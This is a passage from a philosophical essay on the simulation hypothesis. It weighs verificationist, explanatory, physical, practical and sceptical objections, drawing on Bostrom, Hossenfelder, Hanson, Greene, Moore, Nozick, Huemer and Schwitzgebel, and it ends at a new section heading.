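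### Whether an uncheckable claim means anything

In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap imagined two geographers who travel to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. One believes in a material world, and the other thinks that only minds and their perceptions exist. They will agree about the mountain's position, shape and height, and disagree only about whether it is "real" in some further sense. Carnap held that this disagreement has no factual content, because no observation bears on it. *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), by A. J. Ayer, made this idea famous in English as the verification principle. According to the principle, a sentence has factual meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Truths of logic and mathematics are exempt because they hold by definition.

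The verification principle proved hard to state. No number of observations can conclusively verify a general law such as "all copper conducts electricity", so Ayer proposed a weaker test. A sentence passes if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply by themselves. Isaiah Berlin objected that every sentence passes this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this cup is white" together imply that the cup is white, which the premise alone does not. Ayer tightened the test in 1946, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that, for any sentence, either it or its negation passes the new version.

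Critics also pointed out that the verification principle fails its own test, since it is not a truth of logic and no observation supports it. Its defenders can call it a definition, but anyone may reject a definition, especially one that excludes sentences people seem to understand. People understand "a planet orbits a star whose light will never reach the Earth" because they know what planets, stars and distances are, and they understand "I am simulated" in the same way.

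Even someone who accepts the principle need not reject the simulation hypothesis. Ayer required only that a check be possible in principle. Nobody in 1936 could see the far side of the Moon, but he counted "there are mountains on the far side of the Moon" as meaningful because he knew what an observer there would look for. Ruth can describe a check too. Bostrom mentions that the simulators could lift a person into their own level of reality. They could let Ruth see the computer by giving her a body if she is a brain in a vat, or by connecting her program to a robot in the machine room if she is a simulated person.

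A technician in base reality could check whether Ruth is simulated, without moving anybody, by finding her in the computer's memory. It should not matter that Ruth does not do the checking herself. She cannot observe that she is in dreamless sleep, but her sister can, and the claim "Ruth is asleep" is still meaningful.

But the technician cannot verify that her own level is the lowest. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1981 that we would not know the lowest level if we reached it. Observations could therefore refute "this is base reality" but never prove it. The statement still meets Ayer's weaker requirement, since any evidence that Ruth is simulated is evidence against it.

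The charge of meaninglessness works better against the claim that everything computes than against the simulation hypothesis. In *Pancomputationalism*, Müller (2014) considers the remark that a ball's bouncing and coming to rest is all computation. This might mean that computing is a useful way to describe the ball, that a computation explains its motion, or that bouncing is nothing but computing. Müller warns that anyone who holds that everything is a computer has no non-computers to point to, and so must say what would have made something not a computer. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, on her blog Backreaction (2017), similarly regards "we live in a simulation" as trivially true and meaningless if it means only that the universe computes its own laws. The simulation hypothesis escapes this objection because it requires a computer that somebody built, and is false if nobody built one.

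### Whether the extra layer explains anything

Hossenfelder's larger complaint is that "the programmer did it" explains nothing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, he calls the hypothesis lazy because it explains nothing and hardly engages with what physicists have learned.

Suppose Ruth drops her cup. The known laws of physics predict how the pieces scatter, and the prediction is the same whether her world is base reality or a faithful simulation. Philosophers call two theories empirically equivalent when every possible observation fits both equally well. Physicists met such a pair in the early twentieth century. Hendrik Lorentz's theory included the ether, a medium with a true state of rest, and held that moving through it shrank rulers and slowed clocks by exactly the amounts needed to hide the motion. Albert Einstein's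 special relativity gave the same predictions without a hidden state of rest, and physicists preferred it. SelfAwarePatterns' *The right reason to doubt the simulation hypothesis* (2021) applies the same preference to the simulation hypothesis, on the ground that unsimulated reality is the simpler model given the evidence so far.

Probability theory alone does not justify this preference. "The cup is white and chipped" can never be more probable than "the cup is white", because the longer claim includes the shorter one. But "Ruth's world is simulated" does not include "Ruth's world is base reality". Both hypotheses include the known laws. The first adds a computer beneath them, and the second adds that nothing is beneath them. Preferring the second is a judgement about which worlds deserve more credence before any evidence. Schwarz makes this judgement when he compares a hidden layer of reality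 to undetectable angels in a café.

Judging the simulation hypothesis less likely because it assumes more is sensible if there is no other evidence. Bostrom's argument is meant to supply some. Suppose Ruth sees what looks like a famous drawing in a friend's hall. An original requires only an artist, whereas a print also requires a printer and a press. But if she knows that presses produce thousands of prints for every drawing, she should guess that it is a print. The press is no extra assumption, since she already believed in it. Similarly, if Ruth expects her descendants to run a trillion ancestor simulations, she already believes in such computers, so supposing that she is in a simulation adds no new kind of thing to her picture of the world.

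This reply covers only simulations whose makers live in a world like ours. A simulator whose world has physics unlike ours is an additional assumption, which Bostrom's numbers don't support. Ruth has also seen printing presses, whereas nobody has seen an ancestor simulation, so her independent grounds are no stronger than her estimates of what posthuman civilisations will do.

If the argument succeeds, Ruth has a reason to believe in the extra layer, but that does not make the layer a good explanation. Learning that she is simulated would not explain why electrons have the mass they have, unless she also knew why the simulators chose it. In the same way, she could learn that the drawing is a print and still not know why the artist drew a bridge.

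Some philosophers of religion use the hypothesis to explain why a good God would permit evils that human choices do not cause, such as earthquakes and malaria. If we live in a simulation, these evils might result from the free choices of simulators, and the base reality that God created might contain no natural evil. This is an explanation only for someone who already believes in God, and it leaves open why God would let simulators do so much harm.

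### Whether the program could reproduce known physics

Hossenfelder (2021) argues that Bostrom unwittingly makes a large claim about physics by assuming that some algorithm could reproduce everything we observe without using the laws physicists have confirmed. Nobody knows how to obtain general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics from a step-by-step program. Programs can approximate these laws, but the approximations usually violate the symmetries of Einstein's theories, and physicists who looked for such violations in nature found none.

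Sabine Hossenfelder does not think that filling in detail on demand avoids the difficulty. Climate models cannot resolve anything smaller than about ten kilometres, but their makers cannot leave out the smaller processes, because these affect the larger ones. They have to use substitutes, which they test by comparing the model with the real climate. She argues that a simulator has only the simulation, and so could not test its substitutes in this way.

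Aaronson denies that relativity is a special obstacle. Work on quantum gravity suggests that about 10^122 quantum bits could describe the whole observable universe, and an ordinary computer could reproduce their behaviour to high precision in roughly 2^(10^122) steps. In *Because you asked*, Aaronson adds that a simulator could take a trillion years over each second of our experience. He faults the hypothesis "for being unfalsifiable rather than for being falsified". Hossenfelder replied in the comments that she had not called a simulation impossible. Nobody has shown how to make one, and she thinks that people who claim we live in one should first solve the problems that quantum-gravity researchers are working on.

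Hossenfelder's demand is fair when made of someone who asserts that we are simulated. Someone with a credence of only 25% needs reasons for that figure, and uncertainty about the physics is already one reason it is no higher. Aaronson's computer does not help Bostrom, though, because a machine that needs 2^(10^122) steps to produce one universe could not produce millions of histories. Bostrom's argument therefore needs the shortcuts that Hossenfelder doubts.

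The climate comparison is weaker against ancestor simulations, because their makers can compare them with a real world, including records of their own past. In her 2017 post, Hossenfelder considers simulators who take consistent data from their own environment, and replies that the brain would then not be living in a simulation. This does not follow, since a flight simulator that plays recordings of a real engine is still a flight simulator. Her objection still has some force, because nobody has shown that shortcuts could satisfy all the physicists on a planet. That is a reason to lower one's estimate of how many large simulations anyone will run. As SelfAwarePatterns notes, it does not apply to small ones, such as a simulated holiday.

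### Living as though somebody were watching

Ruth might grant all this and still ask what she should do. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, assumes she wants what people usually want, such as a long life, little pain, a good reputation and some influence. She should weigh the outcomes of each action by the probabilities of the worlds she might be in, so even a small credence that she is simulated should affect some of her choices. Hanson, an economist, guesses at the simulators' motives from why people make simulations now, and expects most historical simulations to be entertainment.

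Robin Hanson imagines a future customer who wants to attend a party on the last night of 1999. The program has to simulate only a few hours in one building, with some guests and the view from the windows. If the customer wanders into the street, the program may erase the guests and create pedestrians. A simulated guest who wanted to go on living should therefore keep the customer amused and indoors. She would have no reason to save for retirement or send money to the poor in Ethiopia, because her world lasts only a few hours and contains no Ethiopia.

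Ruth does not know that she is at such a party, but Hanson thinks the possibilities push her in certain directions on average:

- She should live more for today, since many simulations may stop early.
- She should care less about distant people, some of whom may be simple programs, like film extras who mumble "peas and carrots".
- She should seek out important events and keep famous people interested in her, since simulators may play the famous and may stop when they get bored.
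- She should help her world look as if it will become rich, since the simulators' own past led to wealth.
- She should be entertaining, and also praiseworthy in case the simulators reward virtue.

Party simulations could contain a large share of the simulated people who seem to be living through that night, even though each party is small. A full ancestor simulation includes all six billion people who lived through that night, so it would take 60 million parties of 100 guests to match it. But on Bostrom's method of counting brain operations, 60 million eight-hour parties need only about a millionth of the computation for one full history. If simulators used a millionth as much computation on parties as on full histories, half of the simulated people who seem to be living through that night would be at parties. This estimate leaves out the computation needed for the surroundings and the guests'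 memories, though the simulators might copy the memories from a full simulation. Ruth, who is washing up alone on a Tuesday, has some evidence that she is not in a simulation made for entertainment.

Hanson's advice is easier to challenge because nobody knows what the simulators want. He recommends being dramatic and lists violence among the things that make a story dramatic, but a simulator who rewards virtue would want the opposite, and one studying history would want Ruth to do whatever people in base reality did. Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be sound as far as they go, but that they are weak and other considerations partly outweigh them. Caring less about others also carries a moral risk, because mistaking a conscious person for an extra is a worse error than being kind to an extra.

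Hanson accepts that almost none of his advice would apply if every simulation reproduced the whole of history exactly. Only people who want to influence "real" history or impress "real" people would then have anything to reconsider.

### Whether a successful test would be dangerous

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene worries about simulators who do research. To find out what caused the First World War, they might run many histories with slightly different beginnings and compare them. If the people in one history found physical proof that their world was simulated, events there might take a course that no unsimulated history would. The run would then no longer be useful as data, and the simulators might end it.

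Greene compares such an experiment to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun does not fire, the player learns very little, and if it does, the knowledge is no use to him. Likewise, finding a trace of simulation might be fatal, and failing to find one is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a program could produce any observation.

The comparison can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that the experiment reveals a simulation, r the probability that the simulators then end it, K the value of the knowledge and L the loss if our world ends. If a negative result is worth nothing, the expected value of the experiment is

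p × [(1 − r)K − rL]

Whether this is positive or negative does not depend on p. If r is 1% and L is more than 99 times K, the experiment is not worth running, however unlikely it is that we are simulated.

But negative results usually have some value. Astronomers learn about distant galaxies from cosmic rays even if they find no grid, and once the formula includes such a benefit, p matters. If p is one in a trillion and r is 10%, the expected loss among eight billion people is less than a thousandth of one life. Greene would permit an experiment if it is "exceedingly improbable" that it would destroy us. He denies that he is repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God, because his stakes are finite. But when the stakes are finite, a small enough probability can make the expected loss smaller than the benefit.

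Greene exempts philosophy from his warning, and Bostrom agrees. Philosophers in base reality can also think of the simulation argument and should draw the same conclusions from it, so a simulated history does not diverge from the history of base reality when its inhabitants accept the argument. An experiment is different because its result could depend on whether the world is simulated.

Bostrom doubts that we could design a decisive test, mainly because the simulators could fake the results. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) uses the same point to dismiss the danger that a test would lead the simulators to destroy us. It argues that simulators who can monitor a planet would learn of an experiment years in advance and could correct the readings. They would also have seen many other simulated civilisations try such tests, and would be unlikely to destroy each one over a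 flaw they could repair.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, give a four-part reply, with each part meant to work even if the earlier ones fail. They first question whether the simulators care only about unsimulated worlds. If there are three levels and we are equally likely to be on either simulated one, there is a one in two chance that our simulators are themselves simulated. With ten levels, the chance is eight in nine. Simulated simulators might be especially curious about what happens when people discover that they are simulated.

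If people care only about unsimulated worlds, discovering that ours is simulated would probably change little that interests them. They would still face wars, pandemics and a warming climate. Many already believe that somebody created the world, and they go on choosing careers and raising children.

Suppose that discovering we are simulated did change history. A faulty experiment could change people's behaviour in the same way by convincing them, in base reality, that they were simulated. Simulators could therefore learn from our reaction what would happen in their own world after such a mistake.

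The remaining possibility is that a successful experiment would crash the program or alter its laws. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham see no reason to expect this, since a program that badly written might fail at any time. The mere possibility is not a reason for caution either, because simulators might equally end worlds whose inhabitants never investigate.

The argument from mistaken experiments is the most persuasive of the four, because it accepts Greene's assumption that the simulators are historians and still explains how they could use the data. It fails only if a real discovery would have effects that no mistake could reproduce, for instance if people learned to manipulate the program. The argument from levels requires base reality to have enough computing power for deep nesting, which Bostrom expects simulators to prevent.

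### The risk of running simulations

Greene sees a related danger in building simulations of our own, since the computer in base reality must also do the computing for any simulations we run. In his example, Margaret has written a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. The program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs it herself. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and refraining is worth 0.

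The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so if she decides to run the program, she should conclude that she is almost certainly one of them. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one does it, she should therefore refrain. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its effects, gives no stable answer, because running the program looks more dangerous the surer she is that she will run it, and safer the surer she is that she will not.

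Harris uses this to support Bostrom's second option, that almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor simulations. A civilisation that seems to have plenty of computing power should still worry, because the resources it has measured may be simulated. The people it simulates may run simulations of their own, and one of these may exhaust the real computer. Simulators at a lower level may also shut down any world that starts running simulations, to protect themselves. Harris argues that each civilisation has a reason to abstain whatever the others do, unlike countries dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons, which each gain by defecting while others hold back.

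The argument weakens as people come to believe it, because if Ruth's descendants conclude that nobody runs simulations, they should also conclude that they are unsimulated and have nothing to fear. Suppose the end of their world would be a million times as bad as running simulations would be good, and running them inside a simulation carries a 10% risk of ending that world. Fear will stop them only while their credence that they are simulated is above one in 100,000. The argument could still lower credence far below Chalmers's 25%, so it has some force against him. As Bostrom replied, it also fails unless almost everybody abstains from running simulations.

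In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom summarises the paper *Historical Simulations*, which estimates that the technology for running such simulations will become widely available around 2050. It infers that simulators would probably end our world then to avoid simulations within simulations, so planning beyond that date is futile. Even someone who accepted the date should go on planning. If Ruth is 25% confident that she is simulated and certain that every simulation stops in 2050, a pension that pays out after 2050 keeps three quarters of its value to her.

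### Which versions are idle

Bostrom advises us to do roughly what we should do anyway, such as brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals. He reports that the argument has influenced his work on humanity's long-term future more than his private life, and he thinks it may matter to how we develop machine superintelligence.

For a simulation that runs through the whole of history without interference, his advice seems right, and the hypothesis makes almost no practical difference. It does matter to a guest at Hanson's party or a civilisation about to switch on its first ancestor simulation, though neither can know enough about the simulators to draw detailed advice from it. As physics, the hypothesis explains nothing unless it specifies a program, as Beane and colleagues did with their cubic grid. Someone who proposes an undetectable computer without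 giving a further reason for it cannot answer the complaint about simplicity. Bostrom can, but his answer is only as strong as his case that such computers will be common. The charge of meaninglessness applies only to the claim that the universe computes when nothing would count as its not computing.

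## How the hypothesis bears on scepticism about the external world

External-world scepticism is the view that we do not know, or are not justified in believing, ordinary claims about the world outside our minds. It long predates computers, and its best-known arguments come from René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). Descartes was not a sceptic himself. He wanted to find out which of his beliefs could survive the strongest doubt, and he eventually argued that a good God would not let him be mistaken about the existence of physical things.

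In his dream argument, Descartes is sitting by the fire in a dressing gown, but he has often dreamt of sitting there while undressed in bed, and he can find no reliable sign that separates waking from sleep. This doubt does not extend to simple arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. A powerful enough deceiver, however, could make him go wrong every time he added two and three. Descartes therefore decides to suppose that a demon of the greatest power and cunning is deceiving him, and that the sky, the earth and his own hands are tricks.

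A simulation could deceive us more thoroughly than a dream, but it need not deceive us as thoroughly as Descartes's demon. Descartes finally dismissed the possibility that he was dreaming on the ground that memory connects our waking experiences with the rest of our lives, which it never does with dreams. That test would not help someone detect a lifelong simulation, where each day follows from the one before. But unless the simulators tamper with that person's thinking, they can still do simple arithmetic.

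### The argument in its modern form

Philosophers now usually state the argument in terms of a brain in a vat. In a 2020 article for the London School of Economics, Birch puts simulation in its place:

1. I do not know that I am not simulated.
2. If I do not know that I am not simulated, then I do not know that I have two human hands.
3. So I do not know that I have two human hands.

The hands are an example, and the argument applies to almost anything Ruth takes herself to know, including that there is a cup on her table. The usual reason given for the first premise is that a good enough simulation would give her all the experiences she would have had outside it, including the experience of testing whether she was in one.

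The second premise rests on a principle called closure. According to Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, if you know one thing, and believe another because the first implies it, you know the other too. If Ruth counts twelve people at a meeting and infers that the ten needed for a quorum are there, she knows that there is a quorum. Now suppose that only unsimulated people have human hands. If Ruth knew that she had hands, she could infer, and so know, that she was unsimulated. So if she cannot know that she is unsimulated, she does not know that she has hands. Chalmers denies that simulated people lack hands, and if he is right, this argument does not support the premise.

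Closure is plausible, but it does not hold for every property a claim can have. Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, give the example of being surprising. It may be surprising that Tomás is taller than his father but not that he is taller than someone, although the first claim implies the second.

Another argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on closure, so philosophers who reject closure still have to answer it. Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, calls it the underdetermination argument and traces it to Greek and modern philosophy. If Ruth's evidence does not favour a belief over some incompatible alternative, it does not justify the belief. Her evidence is how things seem to her, and things would seem the same in a simulation, so it does not justify her belief that she is looking at a real cup.

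### Moore's reversal

The philosopher G. E. Moore reversed the sceptic's argument. Applied to simulation, his version starts from "I know that I have two human hands", keeps the second premise, and reaches the conclusion "I know that I am not simulated". This seems to beg the question, since nobody who took the simulation hypothesis seriously would grant the starting point.

Birch thinks Moore was inviting us to compare the two arguments. Both are valid and they share a premise, so the choice depends on whether the sceptic's other premise has better support than Moore's. Birch considers what support a sceptic might offer. It is logically possible that Ruth is simulated, but it is also logically possible that she is in agony, and she knows she isn't. Ruth cannot prove that she is unsimulated, but Moore thought people know things they cannot prove. If the sceptic says her premise is obvious,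 Moore can say the same of his. If she cites the science of computing, as Bostrom does, she relies on knowledge of the external world, which supports Moore's premise rather than hers. Birch concludes that Moore has earned a "score-draw", because he cannot persuade the sceptic but she gives nobody else a compelling reason to give up the belief that they have hands.

His answer to the scientific case, which repeats his earlier charge of selective scepticism, is too quick. A barrister can use a witness's statement that he had drunk a bottle of gin to show that his testimony is unreliable, even if she does not trust him. In the same way, a sceptic can use her opponent's science to cast doubt on his other beliefs. Ruth's conditional estimate of how many simulations there would be, supposing that she is unsimulated, also supports the sceptic's first premise without requiring her to know any physics.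 Moore could still reply that he is surer that he has hands than he is of any estimate or indifference principle, and that if they conflict, he should reject the estimate.

A commenter on Birch's article raises a different difficulty, which is that people with incompatible theories can all use Moore's method. An idealist, who thinks that everything is mental, can hold up two hands to prove that the world is immaterial, and someone who believes the simulation hypothesis can do the same to prove that it is virtual.

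Philosophers also dispute whether seeing her hands gives Ruth a reason to think that she is not in a vat. Liberal Mooreans, in the terminology of PhilPapers' *Perception and Skepticism*, hold that it does, because her experience directly justifies her belief that she has hands, and that belief justifies her in rejecting the vat hypothesis. Conservatives deny that experience justifies the belief directly, and many of them think that she first needs some independent justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis.

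A calculation favours the conservatives. Before Ruth opens the kitchen door, she gives 49% to there being a real cup on the table, 1% to there being only a simulated cup, and 50% to seeing no cup. When she opens the door and sees a cup, the last possibility is ruled out. Her credence in a real cup rises from 49% to 98%, but her credence in a simulated cup also rises, from 1% to 2%. Since seeing the cup made the simulated cup more likely, it cannot be her reason for rejecting that possibility. Her confidence that the cup is not simulated must come from the low credence she gave to a simulated cup before she looked. Some liberals answer that ordinary probabilities are the wrong model of how experience justifies belief.

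If Ruth needs a prior justification, Crispin Wright's account may supply one. Wright holds that we are entitled to accept without evidence that we are not in a sceptical scenario, because otherwise we could not justify believing anything. He meant this entitlement to cover possibilities we have no reason to believe, so we may lose it if there is an argument that one of them is likely.

### Knowing about the cup without ruling out the simulation

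Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick accepted the sceptic's first premise and rejected closure. In Dretske's example from 1970, a man at the zoo sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". If they are zebras, they are not mules painted by the zoo, but he has not checked for paint. Dretske concluded that the man knows they are zebras but does not know that they are not painted mules.

Nozick's 1981 theory explains how this could be so. He held that you know something only if you would not have believed it, using the same method, had it been false. If there were no cup on Ruth's table, perhaps because her sister had borrowed it, she would see an empty table and would not believe in the cup, so her belief passes the test. But if she were simulated, she would still believe that she was not. On this theory, then, she knows that there is a cup but does not know that she is unsimulated.

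Critics have found cases where the test is too strict. If you leave a glass of iced lemonade in the hot sun for several hours, you can know that the ice has melted, although you would still believe it if somebody had put the glass in the fridge without telling you. Denying closure also leads to odd results. "I have hands" is logically equivalent to "I have hands and I am not a handless brain in a vat". If Ruth knows the first and sees that they are equivalent, she should know the second, and therefore each of its parts, including that she is not a handless brain in a vat. Nozick avoided this conclusion by denying that a person who knows a conjunction always knows its parts, but that denial is hard to believe.

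Ernest Sosa kept closure and replaced Nozick's test with a safety test. Ruth's belief is safe if she could not easily have held it and been wrong. Her belief that she is not a brain in a vat seems safe, because nobody today can keep a brain alive in a vat and give it experiences of a world. But present technology in Ruth's world is a poor guide to what simulators in base reality could easily do.

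These theories are about knowledge, whereas the simulation argument is about credence. Even if closure fails for knowledge, a claim can never be more probable than something it implies. If having human hands implies being unsimulated, and Ruth's credence that she is unsimulated should be 80%, then her credence that she has human hands should be at most 80%.

Contextualists think that both sides of the dispute can speak truly. A ten-year-old can be tall by the standards of his class and short by those of a basketball team. Similarly, "Ruth knows that there is a cup" may be true in her kitchen, where the standards for knowledge are low, and false in a philosophy seminar, where they are high. Comesaña and Klein object that the sceptic claims Ruth has no justification at all for rejecting the sceptical scenario, not just too little to meet a high standard. Contextualism by itself gives no reason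 to think that Ruth has any.

Timothy Williamson holds that our evidence consists of what we know. This view, which Weatherson used against Bostrom, answers the underdetermination argument more directly. If Ruth is unsimulated and knows that there is a cup, the cup's existence is part of her evidence, and it rules out a simulation without real cups. The reply works only if Ruth knows about the cup, so it explains how she could have knowledge but gives a doubter no reason to think she does.

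### What the simulation argument adds

The older sceptical arguments need only a scenario that we cannot rule out, and nobody has to suspect that it is true. Descartes, for example, did not suspect that there was a demon. Bostrom's argument, by contrast, offers a reason, drawn from accepted science, to give one such scenario a substantial credence.

Dretske's zoo visitor had no reason to suspect that the animals were painted mules. Suppose a keeper now tells him that one in five of the striped animals in the country's zoos are. Even if the animals in front of him are zebras, it is hard to maintain that he still knows that they are. As Comesaña and Klein observe, someone who has a good reason to suspect disguised mules must rule them out before he is justified in believing that he sees zebras. Many replies to scepticism are attempts to explain why Ruth may ignore an alternative that nothing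 supports, and they do not cover what she should do about one that has support.

Bostrom denies that his argument is a variant of Descartes's demon or the brain in a vat. While the traditional sceptic starts from doubt and asks for a reason to give it up, Bostrom starts by trusting what we believe about the world, adds some empirical claims about future technology, and concludes that we should be more confident that at least one of three propositions about civilisations and simulations is true. The mere lack of certainty does not interest him. If a few brains in vats exist somewhere in an infinite universe, perhaps nobody should be absolutely certain of not being one, but so few would give us no ground for serious doubt.

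He is right about the argument's purpose. Someone who accepts it and expects almost all civilisations to destroy themselves can remain as sure that she has hands as she was before. Sceptical consequences follow only for people who, like Bostrom, give the third option substantial credence and accept the indifference principle.

Suppose, then, that Ruth's credence that she is simulated should be 20%, and that simulated people have no real cups. Most philosophers accept that knowledge does not require certainty. Ruth can know where her car is, even though it could have been stolen. But 20% is a lot of doubt by everyday standards. People don't say they know a shop is open when they think there is a one-in-five chance that it is closed, and it would be just as odd to say "I know there is a cup here, but there's a 20% chance that there isn't." On these assumptions, Ruth doesn't know that there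 is a cup, even by the relaxed standards that contextualists allow in everyday conversation.

Followers of Williamson can deny that 20% is the right credence for somebody who can see the cup, but this does not show that Ruth could keep both that credence and her knowledge. To defend her knowledge, a philosopher has to argue that her credence should be lower or agree with Chalmers that a simulated cup is a real cup.

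The doubt would still be milder than Descartes's. Ruth would be 80% confident that there is a cup, whereas a traditional sceptic tells her to suspend judgement. She could also keep believing that something exists outside her mind, because a simulation needs a computer to run on.

### The case for a very low prior

One reply to scepticism holds that the ordinary world explains our experience better than any deceiver does. Huemer (2016) develops this reply with probabilities in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*. He begins with the broad hypothesis that I am a brain in a vat and scientists are stimulating me to have some experiences or other. This hypothesis predicts almost nothing. To show how few possible experiences would make sense, Huemer had a computer generate 200 images by putting a random colour at each point of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. All of them looked like television static.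 Almost every sequence of experiences that a computer could feed to a brain would be equally meaningless.

A sceptic will say that scientists don't choose experiences at random. Huemer answers that few of their possible purposes would lead them to give a brain a life like ours. They might want to give it pleasure, make it laugh, improve its morals or show it nothing but purple. Their equipment might also be slow or faulty, and their program would need billions of lines of code without a noticeable bug. The ordinary hypothesis, that we perceive lasting objects that obey laws, leads us to expect to see steady cups. Huemer thinks it is fair to include lasting objects in that hypothesis, because the sceptic's hypothesis also includes them, in the vat and the computer.

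The sceptic can narrow her hypothesis by stipulating that the scientists want to give the brain an orderly life and are able to do it. The narrow hypothesis does predict steady cups, but it pays for this with a lower prior:

P(vat and orderly life) = P(vat) × P(orderly life | vat)

If the broad hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat has a prior probability of 1%, and one vat in a million would produce an orderly life, then the narrow hypothesis that one is in such a vat has a prior probability of one in a hundred million. When the economist Bryan Caplan asked why we should not compare the theory that we perceive the real world with the theory that we are in a simulation of it, Huemer replied that one can always add assumptions to a theory to make it fit the evidence. He compares the vat hypothesis to the theory that God pushes the planets along their orbits, which nobody prefers to gravity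 because it fits the observed orbits but would have fitted any others too.

This argument is good against a vat that nobody has any reason to believe in, but weaker against ancestor simulations. Their makers want to reproduce ordinary lives, and Bostrom gives an independent reason to expect many of them. His fraction also counts only people with experiences like ours, so it excludes the brains that see static or purple. Huemer's remarks about purposes bear on how many simulations of ordinary lives anyone would make. But if a civilisation ran a trillion simulations and only one in a million portrayed ordinary life, there would still be a million simulations of ordinary life.

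Huemer thinks that if someone proposed a different source of our experiences that could explain only experiences roughly like ours, we would take it seriously as a new theory about the nature of reality, not a sceptical one. Copernicus contradicted the appearance that the Sun moves round the Earth, yet nobody calls him a sceptic about astronomy. His theory explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it would have been undermined if they had not. Bostrom's hypothesis only partly meets this standard. Ancestor simulations should contain people with lives like those of the simulators' ancestors, but almost anything could happen in such a life because the simulators can intervene.

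Schwarz reaches a low prior without Huemer's calculations. He points out that he could have exactly his present experience of typing in a café while really being Napoleon, directing troops on a battlefield. He says rationality requires us to give negligible credence to scenarios in which experience is so deceptive, and his first premise is that simulation scenarios deserve the same treatment. Even if simulated tables are real, his objection to hidden layers of reality still applies. He admits that all this begs the question, so it gives no one a reason to change their prior, whether or not they already share his. This is the same stalemate that Birch found in Moore, except that it concerns priors.

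His second premise is that his rich and coherent experience is more likely outside simulations than inside them, because most programs that generated experiences would generate chaotic ones. One objection is that simulators would want coherence. He replies that the computers might have come about by random fluctuations, and that we know nothing in advance about the aims of any simulators. The point about random fluctuations does not apply to the simulation hypothesis as Bostrom and Chalmers discuss it, since their version requires somebody to have built the computer. The point about aims is right about simulators in general, but we can describe the purpose of ancestor simulations, and Bostrom's estimate of their number relies on what people like us might do.

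### One per cent scepticism

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that a credence as low as Schwarz's is overconfident. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *1% Skepticism*, recommends about 99% confidence that the world is roughly as it seems, and about 1% for all radically sceptical scenarios together. In Schwitzgebel's 2014 manuscript of the paper, the range is 0.1% to 1%, give or take a factor of ten, and he builds it up from several sources of doubt:

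- He gives about 0.1% to the possibility that he is dreaming. He thinks that dreams are sketchy and that written words in them will not stay put, but respected dream researchers disagree, and he would not risk a thousand dollars to win one dollar by betting on his view.
- He gives roughly another 0.1% to living in a simulation that is small or unstable, for example one that began a few minutes ago. Large and stable simulations do not count, because he accepts that cups and houses could exist in them.
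- He gives a similar figure to cosmological possibilities, such as being a Boltzmann brain or the trial run of a careless creator.

By contrast, he assigns a probability of less than 0.0001% to the hypothesis that aliens put his brain in a vat last night, because there is no evidence for it.

Schwitzgebel argues that lower figures require too much confidence in philosophy. Suppose that Ruth is 99% sure that Schwarz is right about priors, and that if he is wrong she should give a 10% credence to being in a small simulation. Her credence should then be at least 0.1%. To get it down to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure of a disputed theory of rationality. Schwarz's comparison with the plum jam worlds does not answer this, because Schwitzgebel asks for positive grounds before giving a scenario even 0.1%. The fact that people dream every night gives some grounds for the dream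 scenario, and faster computers give some for simulation, but nothing similar supports the plum jam worlds.

He also considers whether such doubts undermine themselves, since a person in a small simulation would have poor evidence about simulations. Suppose you know the outside world only through video feeds, and the feeds show evidence that they are unreliable. It would be strange to ignore that evidence and trust the feeds. Schwitzgebel accepts that high confidence in one particular sceptical scenario is probably unstable, but a small credence spread over several of them does not have this problem.

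Such a credence can occasionally affect what someone does. Schwitzgebel was once walking to the library across an empty campus, thinking about dream research, when he spread his arms and leapt in case he was dreaming and could fly. He later calculated the leap's expected value, putting the chance that he was dreaming at 0.3%, the chance of flying in a dream at 50%, the value of flying at 100 and the value of an awkward hop while awake at −0.1. That made the leap worth about 0.05, slightly better than walking on.

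Schwitzgebel does not say whether a 1% sceptic knows that she has hands. In a later blog post, *Credence-First Skepticism* (2022), he recommends leaving knowledge out of the discussion, because sceptical scenarios grip people through the chance that they are true. Clayton Littlejohn objects in the comments that we want more than a high credence. Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, and all we know about Agnes is that she was one of the 100. We should be 99% confident that she took part, but we would still wonder whether she did. Littlejohn thinks sceptical arguments disturb us because we fear we lack some better connection to the truth, which more confidence would not supply.

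Lotteries raise the same difficulty. Someone with one ticket in a million can be almost certain that she will lose, yet most philosophers deny that she knows it before the draw. Huemer suggests that this is because she knows that one ticket will win, and that her grounds for thinking her own ticket will lose apply equally to that one. He adds that the brain-in-a-vat case is different, because we have no reason to think that similar grounds for rejecting sceptical scenarios have misled anyone.

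The simulation argument could remove this difference. If Ruth became convinced that even one in a million people with experiences like hers was simulated, she would know that somebody with the same grounds for thinking herself unsimulated was wrong. On Huemer's suggestion, she might then not be justified in believing that she was unsimulated, however good the odds. But the suggestion would also threaten ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that a parked car is still where its owner left it. Thieves take a few cars every night from owners who remember where they parked, yet Huemer himself thinks he is justified in believing that his car is where he left it. If Ruth can know where her car is despite the thieves, a few simulated people should not stop her from knowing that there is a cup on her table.

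## Whether a simulated person could truly say "I am simulated"

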